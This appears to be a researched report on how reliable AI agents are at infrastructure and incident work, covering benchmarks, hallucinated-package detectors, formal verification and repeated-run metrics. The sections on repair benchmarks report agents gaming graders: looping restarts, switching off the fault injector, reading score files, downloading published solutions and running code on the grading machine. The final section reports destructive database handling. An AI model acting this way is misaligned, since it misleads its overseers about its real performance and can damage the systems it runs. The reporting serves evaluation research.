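A model that writes code from memory, unlike an agent that can inspect a live system, has no way to notice that the software has changed. For example, Kubernetes 1.22 stopped accepting an old format for the object that routes outside traffic to a service, but a model that learned mainly from older files may still use that format. An up-to-date model may also produce unusable files for a team that hasn't upgraded, because the current format fails on Kubernetes 1.18.

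A direct test of version drift would give a model the same task for two versions of a library, one released before the model's training ended and one after, and run the code under each. The Terraform studies described earlier are less direct, because they looked for outdated settings among a model's errors. Outdated knowledge explained few of GPT-4o's errors but was typical of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. It may account for a larger share of errors as models invent fewer settings, but two studies with different tasks can't establish that.

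Version drift should be easier to fix than unfamiliar faults, because a team knows which versions it runs and can put the right documentation in the prompt, as Nekrasov and colleagues did for Terraform.

Using a withdrawn setting tends to cause an error, but other mismatches between versions tend not to. The fault catalogue in *SRE-Marathon* includes a case where the code looks for a setting under its new name while the deployment still uses the old one. The service starts normally but never receives the value. A model that writes configuration for an older version of a program could create the same fault, and checking that the file is valid would not catch it.

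### Newer models

The SREGym results come from models of spring 2026, and newer models do far better on at least part of the benchmark. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published scores on SREGym-Lite, a set of 17 faults. Claude Sonnet 5 fully succeeded in 45.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each in 76.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 85.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 100% by October. Some of the gain may come from the software around the models, because Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5.5 ran inside Devin Oncall, a product of the company that published the list, and the others ran inside rival agents. CloudThinker, a rival agent, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

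This is progress on diagnosis and repair, but it's weaker evidence about brittleness. An agent that can solve 84% of all such faults would have about a 5% chance of solving every one in a random set of 17. SREGym has also been public since May, so developers have had months to learn from its problems, and its faults may no longer be unfamiliar.

A simpler system can diagnose most faults in a fixed set when it has been prepared for them. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), who also worked on SREGym, wrote a program that collects evidence from the faulty system and lists possible causes. A model called Jev, which can only choose among the options it receives, then picks one. With no agent involved, this method passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on an earlier set of 21 faults. It passed all five attempts on 16 faults and failed all five on the other five, so rerunning it on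 a fault it can't handle would not help.

Rachleff and colleagues themselves write that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause. Their product runs a second agent to look for mistakes such as treating a recent deployment as proof of what went wrong. Results on Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* are also less favourable than those on SREGym-Lite. The benchmark contains 1,079 incidents and 50 gigabytes of telemetry from a system of 19 services. The best models tested named the right cause 25% of the time, and models gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents.

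### Whether people do better

Engineers also struggle with failures they have never seen, so a fall in accuracy may not be unique to models. Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer would pursue several hypotheses until the real cause emerged, but they tested no engineers. Tian and colleagues didn't test any either, and their only comparison without a language model was the table of rules. These benchmarks therefore don't show whether engineers' success rate would fall less than Stratus's, which fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. It might well fall as far on the retry storm, because metastable failures are notoriously hard to diagnose. The disk case supports the critics better, since the agents overlooked a routine check.

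The comparison with people matters when a company decides who should respond first to an incident. It matters less when an engineer decides whether to check a diagnosis, because diagnoses that are right a fifth of the time need checking even if a colleague would have done no better. People also differ in what they overlook. A stuck team can call someone who knows about storage, whereas all nine agent runs on the failing disk missed the fault.

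## Checking an output before it is used

Before acting on a model's output, a team can check it with an oracle, the software testers' term for any procedure that decides whether a result is correct. Some oracles look up a claim in a list or compare it with a rule. Others run the output or prove what it would do if it ran. A team can also compare the output with the model's other answers to the same question, or have a second model review it.

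Hallucination is the only one of the four faults that is visible in a single output, because bias, overconfidence and brittleness are patterns across many outputs. If bias causes a wrong diagnosis, an oracle can therefore reject the diagnosis without revealing the bias.

### Detectors for invented packages

A package detector extracts the package names from code a model has written and looks each one up in the registry. This check doesn't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, so recent detectors also examine the package's public record.

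In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a two-layer detector. The first layer looks up the name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier assesses it using ten features, such as the number of maintainers, a link to a GitHub page and the name's resemblance to a popular one. If the package doesn't exist, the detector searches a table of 24 import names that differ from their package names, so that `import cv2` leads it to check `opencv-python`. The detector uses the table only after a failed lookup, because otherwise an attacker could publish a package called `cv2` and the detector would treat it as the real library.

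When the detector flags a name, the system runs the model again at a higher temperature, which makes its output more random. If the second attempt also fails, the system sends the request to a larger model. Raj and Sahu tested this on 300 Python requests, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the fallback. The small model produced clean code on the first attempt for 186 requests and on the retry for 28. The large model produced clean code for 14 more, and the remaining 72 requests never got any.

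The small model failed twice on 0% to 10% of routine requests and on 40% to 73% of those designed to elicit invented names. Raj and Sahu call these figures hallucination rates, but the figures also include the detector's mistakes. An early version gave up on 79% of requests, largely because it mistook words and abbreviations such as `github` and `np` for packages and didn't recognize import names. Fixing these errors brought the figure down to about 29%, though on a larger set of requests.

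Some of these mistakes probably remain. Of the detector's 179 flags, 90 were for names that exist on PyPI and would have passed a plain lookup. Raj and Sahu regard these names as lookalikes of well-known projects. However, 54 of the 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Apart from the capitals in `PIL`, these are the correct names for importing Pillow, scikit-image and four other real libraries, and they are wrong only in an install command.

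The classifier is also easy to fool. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link account for 82% of its signal, and a hand-written rule using only those two features did as well. An attacker could supply a convincing record for a malicious package.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, replace the yes-or-no flag with a probability. Each detection rule starts with *α* imaginary correct alarms and *β* imaginary false ones. As people check real alarms, the *s* correct ones and *f* false ones join the count:

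P(alarm is correct) = (*α* + *s*)/(*α* + *β* + *s* + *f*)

The rule that flags a name missing from PyPI starts with a count of 98 correct alarms and 2 false ones, which puts the chance that an alarm is correct at 98%. The rule that flags a package less than 180 days old with no listed author starts with 3 correct and 7 false, or 30%. After 20 false alarms in a row, the first rule would fall to 82% (98/120) and the second to 10% (3/30). The second falls further because Hillah and colleagues gave little weight to its starting figure, which is a guess by engineers. A team can then set separate thresholds for review and blocking, for example sending any package above 20% to a person and blocking any above 90%.

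Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 programs from six models. In the 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks, the models invented no packages. This is well below Churilov's rates, perhaps because the tasks came from a benchmark built around mainstream libraries. The other 600 programs answered requests for obscure or made-up libraries. In those programs, the rules about package records raised ten alarms that a plain lookup would not have raised. All ten concerned two young packages named in the requests, and either may be a legitimate project. The detector can bring such packages to a person's attention, but ten alarms about two packages are too little evidence to show whether 30% is the right probability.

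### Why most alarms can be false

When invented package names are rare, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose a detector flags 95% of invented names (its sensitivity) and accepts 95% of real ones (its specificity). If it read 10,000 package mentions, of which 4% were invented, it would flag 380 invented names and 480 real ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
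|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Real | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 860 | 9,140 | 10,000 |

Only 380 of the 860 alarms (44%) are true. If 0.4% of the mentions were invented, 38 of 536 alarms (7%) would be true. On code like the ordinary tasks in Hillah and colleagues' test, every alarm would be false.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only 20 true alarms, whereas raising the specificity to 99.5% would cut false alarms from 480 to 48 and make 89% of alarms true. This is why the handling of import names matters so much. A team can also run a slower second check on just the 860 flagged names, but that won't catch the 20 invented names the detector accepted.

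### Schemas, dry runs and policies

A setting can be checked against its schema, which serves the same purpose as the registry. A dry run goes further and works out what a change would do without making it. Terraform's plan, for instance, lists the resources that a change would create, alter or delete. A program can then check the plan against the team's policies, such as a rule that no change may delete a production database.

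Policy checks can catch errors in valid files. If an automatic repair deletes a field that the model invented to restrict access to a service, the file will pass the schema check but fail a policy that requires the restriction. Policies can also catch some effects of bias. For example, a list of approved providers would catch a model's silent replacement of the user's speech service with another company's, unless the new service was also on the list.

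AWS sells a more formal version. In *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) describe translating a company's written policies into formal logic and checking a model's outputs against them. They say this gives "full coverage", but that can only mean coverage of what the policies mention. GPT-4o, for example, wrote an ordinary cluster for a user who had asked for a serverless one. A policy check would have caught the error only if someone had already written a rule about cluster types.

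### Running the output

A team can run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to real data or systems. Running the code reveals errors that lookups miss, such as a call that passes the wrong arguments to a real function. The package lookup should still come first, because installing a package can run a stranger's code.

Tests can catch wrong code whether or not the task was familiar to the model. But they cover only the inputs they try and the results they specify. If no test measures speed, a trading platform written in Python may pass them all and still be too slow. If the same model wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

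A fuzzer automatically generates inputs for a program, often by the million, and usually looks for crashes, but many wrong results don't cause a crash. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called Code-Augur, in which a model proposes conditions that should always hold, such as two parts of a program agreeing on the number of channels. The system adds these conditions to the code as assertions, and a fuzzer tries to violate them. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than rival agents. A violated assertion may mean that the code is wrong or that the model misunderstood it, so someone still has to decide which.

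The order of events is harder to test. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, gives the example of Paxos, a method that several machines use to agree on a value. The events in a single round between three machines can occur in more than 90,000 orders, even if no messages are lost or repeated. A test suite will try only a few of them.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification covers every case at once. An engineer or a model states a property mathematically, such as "this program never crashes on an input below a certain size", and writes a proof of it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that hallucination does little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

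Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest example so far, in which its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests and restated the expected outcome of each as a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs cover every input up to a set size, whereas a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

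The no-crash proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) apply under narrow conditions. They cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A library with these proofs could still return wrong answers, or crash when two threads use it at once.

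Most servers don't use RISC-V processors either. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a separate proof about a Linux program on the much more common x86 design. Both projects examine the compiled program, so their results hold even if the compiler has bugs.

AWS announced Project C2, which uses failed proofs to find bugs, on November 30, 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, describes its steps:

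1. A language model reads the code and its documentation to infer what the code should do.
2. The system tries to prove that the code does this in every case.
3. If the proof fails at some point, the system writes an ordinary test to confirm that the bug is real.
4. It rates the bug's severity and suggests a fix.

The third step matters because a failed proof may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough. According to Brooker, the method found over 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. Wheatley mentions one, in a database used by payment systems, that could have charged customers twice. The test confirms what the code does, but whether that is a bug depends on the first step, where the model could have misread what the code was meant to do.

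### What a proof leaves out

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes looked for bugs in a compression library that came with a proof. Ten agents had written the library and proved that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. kirancodes removed the proofs and had Claude attack the code with fuzzers. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the library's archive reader, which had no proofs and crashed on a file whose stated size was several exabytes. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assumed to be correct.

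A proof can also be valid but useless because it proves the wrong property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalize the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model's version required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

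The mathematical model may not match the software, either. In another of their examples, Claude had to describe how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's description passed every check, but it essentially repeated the one in the original research paper on the method and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real system.

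Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they stand to gain if readers believe experts are needed, but their examples are hard to dismiss. A team that relies on a proof can let the checker verify it, but the team still has to read the property being proved and the assumptions.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Often there is no list, test or proof to check an answer against. The team can then ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much they differ in meaning, so that two wordings of the same answer count as one. For code, "meaning" is what the program does:

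1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. The team runs them all on the same inputs and groups the programs whose outputs are identical.
3. It calculates the entropy from the share *pₖ* of programs in each group: *H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*.
4. If *H* is above a threshold, the team rejects the code or passes it to a person.

If all ten programs behave alike, *H* is 0. If eight behave one way and two another, it is 0.50 (−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2). If all ten behave differently, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten programs.

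No general method can determine whether two programs behave alike on every input, so *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compares programs on a set of test inputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which traces a program's behaviour for classes of input at once.

How the programs are grouped strongly affects how well entropy predicts correctness. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that language models built to compare the meaning of sentences tend to put all the programs into one group. The entropy is then 0 whether the code is right or wrong, so it predicts correctness about as well as chance. Grouping the programs by behaviour worked better, with a smaller gain for Java than for Python.

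The method assumes that correct programs give the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways, as *UCoder* (2025) states. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (2023) offers some support for this, putting the probability of drawing two programs that behave alike and are both wrong at about 9%. But entropy alone doesn't show whether the largest group is right. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes two tasks on which ten programs split into groups of eight and two. The tasks had the same entropy but differed in correctness, and the paper proposes also measuring how far apart the groups' outputs are.

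### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment with fifteen answers per question. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when all fifteen answers contained the same mistake. The paper also cites a test on hard science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

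Chance in sampling doesn't fully explain such errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several questions produced the same unanimous wrong answer for everyone who ran them. Some of this agreement came from the models' tendency to favor certain positions in a multiple-choice list, a preference that wouldn't affect code.

Agreement is still useful when nothing better is available. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' devices and found that agreement among five answers detected errors better than any signal from a single answer, such as its length or the model's confidence. Like the other experiments on repeated errors, this one used general questions, so the exact figures may not apply to code or incidents.

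But the recurring package names and the nine SREGym runs that all overlooked the failing disk show that the same problem exists in software work. Checking whether samples agree can expose guesswork, including on unfamiliar inputs, if the guesses vary, but it can't expose a bias that every sample shares.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review things that no program can test, such as an explanation or the wording of a specification, but its usefulness depends on its own knowledge of the subject. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a study in which finance professionals wrote 160 questions and experts graded 1,200 model answers. LLM judges that had no reference answer agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. A second model that would not have considered a failing disk is therefore unlikely to point out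 that the first model overlooked it.

Two models from the same family may share invented answers as well as gaps in knowledge. In Raj and Sahu's test, the larger Llama model failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received after the smaller one had failed, and it often invented the same names as the smaller one. Raj and Sahu recommend pairing models from different families, but they didn't test this. The requests that reached the larger model were the hardest, so an unrelated model might have failed on many of them too.

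Reviewers miss errors even in formal work. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models wrote specifications, some of which accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. LLM judges missed a quarter of these failures. Presentation order and flattering descriptions can also sway judges, so it is probably safer to ask a narrow question with the evidence attached ("does this log line show a refused connection?") than to ask whether a diagnosis is good.

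### Checking the evidence in a diagnosis

A program can check some claims in a diagnosis against the telemetry, so those claims need no second opinion. In the checkout incident, the agent cited a log line from 14:04 and named the 14:00 release as the cause.

The team can make the log line checkable by requiring the agent to attach the search that found it. A program then repeats the search and compares the text word for word. The invented line would fail this check. A real line can also fail if the system has since deleted it or the agent has shortened it, so the check should run promptly and the agent should copy lines exactly. Passing shows only that the line exists, and a genuine refused connection might still have come from an unrelated test.

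The second check is whether the supposed cause came before the effect. The result depends on which time the program uses as the start of the trouble. The alert came at 14:10, ten minutes after the release, so a program that used the alert time would accept the agent's explanation. But disk writes had begun to slow at 13:40. A program that used the earliest abnormal measurement in checkout and everything it depends on would reject the explanation, because the release came twenty minutes after the slowdown began.

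If a model habitually blames releases, this check would catch the error whenever the timing rules the release out. It can't settle cases where two events are only seconds apart, because the clocks on different machines may differ. It also accepts any event that happened early enough, whether or not it had an effect. If the disk had begun to fail at 14:05, the release would have passed the check even though it didn't cause the failure.

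The team could then check machines still running the old version. If payments failed there too, the release would be a less likely cause. It could still be responsible, because a faulty new version can overload a database that both versions share.

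## Measuring reliability across tasks and repeated runs

Checking single outputs can catch individual mistakes, but to decide how far to rely on an agent, a team also needs to know how often it is right. Most published figures for this come from benchmarks. A benchmark score supports a claim of reliability only if the answers counted as successes are correct, based on evidence and reached without shortcuts, and if the agent can repeat them.

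### Scores that reward a wrong cause

A written diagnosis is hard to grade because two correct answers can use different words, yet many researchers measure how closely the wording resembles a reference answer. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used four such measures to grade eight models on public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The models received a short summary of each incident, without any sentence that revealed the cause, and had to say what had gone wrong.

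In one of these incidents, in July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. The model's answer scored well even though it was vague and wrong, attributing the problem to "the backend service, API, or database" that handled the uploads.

One of the measures, ROUGE-L, shows how this happens. It looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form:

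ROUGE-L = 2*L*/(*m* + *n*)

Here *L* is the length of the shared sequence, and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts. The reference has 23 words and the model's answer has 39. They share eight words in order ("file", "upload", "due", "to", "the", "service", "users", "files"), so the wrong answer scores 16/62, or 26 out of 100. Without past incidents to imitate, the models' top-ranked answers averaged less than 17 for every provider. A short correct answer, "A faulty load balancer configuration", would score 21 because it shares three words with the reference.

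Tran and colleagues note that descriptions of causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B the cause. The symptom is already in the summary, so a model can get credit for repeating it even if it only guesses the cause.

BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, has much the same weakness. The average BERTScore for root causes was between 77 and 82 for every model and provider, but when Tran and colleagues read 375 root causes from three of the models, they found only 26.4% correct. BERTScore also failed to reflect a large difference between models. GPT-4.1 proposed a correct mitigation for 49 of 125 incidents and Qwen3-32B for 28. Yet their average BERTScores for mitigation were within a point of each other for every provider, and Qwen3-32B's was higher for three of the five providers.

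The 26.4% figure is weak evidence of how well an agent with access to telemetry would do. Nothing in a summary about failed uploads suggests that a load balancer is the cause, so the best response may have been to admit that there wasn't enough evidence. The three models did this in only 16 of the 375 cases, and the study counted those answers as incorrect.

A score can mislead even when every answer is yes or no. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models whether short log extracts were anomalous, and half of the extracts were. A model that always answered "anomaly" would find every anomaly (100% recall), and half its alarms would be right (50% precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, would be 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67. Patel and colleagues therefore also report how often each model answers "anomaly".

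### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without having established it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, measured how often this happens. They injected 754 faults into two demonstration applications, Online Boutique and a railway booking system called TrainTicket, and saved a snapshot of each incident. When an agent uses one of the usual tools to investigate, the benchmark returns the reply recorded at the time of the incident. Every agent therefore sees the same incident but chooses what to look at.

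Each case comes with a graph of the facts an investigation has to establish and how they depend on one another. In one TrainTicket case, the agent initially knows only that payments are failing. It has to find out which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service and read its logs, which show that the database is rejecting writes because it is in read-only mode. The benchmark accepts different routes to the same facts. It grades the observations the agent collected, not the agent's account of its reasoning.

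The best of eleven models correctly identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of Online Boutique cases and 68% of TrainTicket cases. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases. Since its accuracy cannot exceed the best model's, at least 42% of its correct diagnoses on each system lacked complete evidence.

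Agents built on the same model also differed in ways that accuracy did not show. When Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed (GLM-5.1) and changed the software around it, accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of investigations with complete evidence varied substantially.

Missing evidence can matter even when the answer is right, because the benchmark gives agents a list of allowed components and fault types, which makes guessing easier than it would be in a real incident. An agent that guesses well because certain faults are common will also do worse when the mix of faults changes, as would the agent in the checkout incident that always blames the latest release. Missing evidence does not always mean that an agent guessed, since an experienced engineer may recognize a fault from a single log line, and each graph reflects its makers' view of how much evidence is enough.

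Clark and colleagues, who built SREGym, object to snapshots altogether because an agent working from one can't try an action and watch how the system responds. Wang and colleagues argue that the same injected fault can vary in severity between live runs, so two agents may not face the same problem. Snapshots seem better for comparing diagnoses, but testing a repair requires a live system.

### Repairs that silence the alert

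IBM's ITBench benchmark counts an incident as repaired when its alert clears, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). An agent can therefore pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting everything in a loop. Clark and colleagues take this figure from an earlier paper on the agent Stratus.

Another loophole in ITBench is that the agent can see the program that injects the fault and switch it off. In some benchmarks, switching off the program is the only remedy, because they inject a symptom, such as dropped network packets, with no underlying defect to correct.

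A newer version, ITBench-AA, grades only the diagnosis, so models cannot fake a repair. The leading models scored below 50% when Artificial Analysis and IBM (2026) launched it in May, though newer models may since have exceeded that score.

SREGym injects real defects and hides the injection from the agent. After the repair, a program checks whether the defect is gone, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the application and its cluster are healthy. A restart that leaves the defect in place would fail this check. For metastable failures, the program continues monitoring in case the overload returns.

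An agent may target the grader even when a benchmark checks the live system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agent-model combinations on 12 infrastructure tasks and found 22 commands that probed the grading system. Most only listed or collected its files, but one agent ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues kept the scores from these runs but disclosed the behaviour. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, an agent found a way to run its own code on the grading machine.

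### A checklist for the judge

No program can decide whether a free-text diagnosis is right, so SREGym gives that job to an LLM judge. To limit how much depends on the judge's general impression, Clark and colleagues have it compare the diagnosis with the known cause and answer nine yes-or-no questions, with evidence for each:

- Three questions ask where the fault began, for example whether the diagnosis confuses the faulty component with one that only shows the symptoms.
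- Three ask what the fault was, including concrete details such as the wrong port number.
- Three ask how far it extended, for example whether the diagnosis blames components that were not involved.

A diagnosis passes if it gets at least seven yes answers out of nine. One that identifies the right component but is entirely wrong about the fault cannot pass, because failing all three questions in one group leaves at most six. A vague diagnosis might still pass. If the user service has a wrong port, "the user service is misconfigured, so user requests fail" could get seven yes answers without mentioning the port.

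To test the judge, Clark and colleagues had an expert grade 100 of the diagnoses independently. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 95. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a diagnosis. Kappa was 0.90, which implies chance agreement of about 50%: (0.95 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

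Two other judges using the same checklist agreed less well with the expert, with a kappa of 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for Kimi K2.5. The two models agreed with each other on 97 of the 100 diagnoses (kappa 0.94), and Clark and colleagues conclude that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. However, the models also shared most of their disagreements with the expert. GPT-5.4 differed from the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi on 12. Because the verdicts were yes or no and the models differed from each other on only three, both must have given the opposite verdict to the expert on the same 12 diagnoses. A second model's agreement would not have exposed those disagreements.

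The default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did clearly better, but the test was small, with one expert and 100 diagnoses. Two of the four agents it graded also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and judges may score output from their own model too highly.

Incident-Arena scores only the repair, not the diagnosis, because Fu and colleagues found that automatic checks of a diagnosis's wording broke easily and that a grading guide was too subjective. This makes the score more objective, but an agent gets full credit for a repair even if it misunderstood the fault.

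### One success or every success

Benchmarks that run each task several times report the results in two very different ways. The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* to measure reliability over repeated trials. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*:

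pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

| Success rate per run | At least one of 3 | All 3 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 85.7% | 35.8% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 97.0% | 81.8% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time will complete twenty runs without a failure only 36% of the time. Even at 99%, it will fail at least once in nearly a fifth of twenty-run series.

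In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when a task counted as solved only if all three runs succeeded, rather than at least one.

Each measure suits a different use. If an agent writes code in a sandbox and good tests can pick out a correct version, one success in three attempts may be all the team needs. If the agent acts on a production system without supervision, the team needs it to succeed on every attempt.

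A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds in three out of three runs could have a true success rate as low as 37%, because an agent with that rate would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. By the same 5% threshold, an agent that succeeds in twenty out of twenty runs could have a true rate as low as 86%.

### Why the runs are not independent

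*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^*k* equals the single-run rate to the power *k* only if the runs are independent. Real results can differ greatly from this formula. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or granting an employee access to a program. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If every run had that chance independently, it would have passed all twenty runs on about 0.03% of tasks, but it passed all twenty on 47.5%.

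Tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, even if it starts afresh each time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. A smaller model in the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 11% of tasks every time, 78% sometimes and 11% never. For most tasks, a team could have learned little from a single trial run about whether the next would succeed.

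The single-run score also understates the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs, nine points below Opus 5, but passed all twenty runs on only 17.6% of tasks, thirty points below. More of Opus 5's successes came from tasks it passed every time, and a team can find those tasks and delegate them. The tasks tested were not software operations, so the exact figures may not apply to incidents.

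Runs can also affect one another directly. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt because data left over from one run could help or hinder the next. Production systems have no such reset, and agents that keep notes may repeat an earlier mistake. When a model's maker updates it, the results of all later runs can change together.

Two successful runs may still differ in ways that matter to a team. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent is harder to audit when its steps vary and harder to budget for when its costs do. In InfraBench, a single attempt at one task took 1,630 steps and used about 60 million input tokens.

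### Repairs under traffic and after a restart

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, combines repeated runs with a strict test of repairs. Its 20 tasks use three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. The agent has an hour to repair the fault with limited permissions. A program then applies two tests, and the agent has to pass both:

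1. The outcome test sends fresh traffic for three minutes and checks the error rate, the response time and the share of requests that succeed.
2. The safety test restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

Fu and colleagues ran ten models three times per task at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 runs in all. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, passed about 64% of its runs. The table shows each model's average across all its settings.

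| Model | Runs passed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | $1.49 |

The agent made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, but only 59% of those 1,638 runs passed. About half of the failed runs failed the outcome test alone, usually because the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a queue of delayed work was still draining or duplicate records remained. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check. In some of these, the agent had spoiled its own repair, for example by setting a limit on database connections correctly and then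 raising it too far. A benchmark that only compared the agent's changes with the reference solution would have counted all 1,638 runs as successes.

Longer reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly, if at all. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose by 4.6 percentage points from the lowest setting to the highest, which is within the margin of error, while the average cost rose by a factor of 2.3.

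Twenty tasks are too few to rank models precisely. A pass rate of 64% over 60 runs has a standard error of between 6 and 11 percentage points, depending on how similar the results of the three runs on each task are. Fu and colleagues therefore calculate their error bars by resampling whole tasks, and they say the bars are too wide to distinguish closely matched models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

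Those models both scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, though they ran inside other agents. Fu and colleagues designed their tasks around known weaknesses of leading models and set stricter requirements for each repair, so a lower score on them is unsurprising.

### Damage from failed attempts

A pass rate treats all failures alike, but some leave the system worse off. Gao and colleagues looked for such damage in InfraBench, which covers physical servers and storage systems as well as applications. With 13 of the 18 combinations of agent and model, the agent opened a database to diagnose it before copying its log of recent changes in at least one recovery attempt. Opening the database can overwrite that log and destroy the data needed for the recovery.

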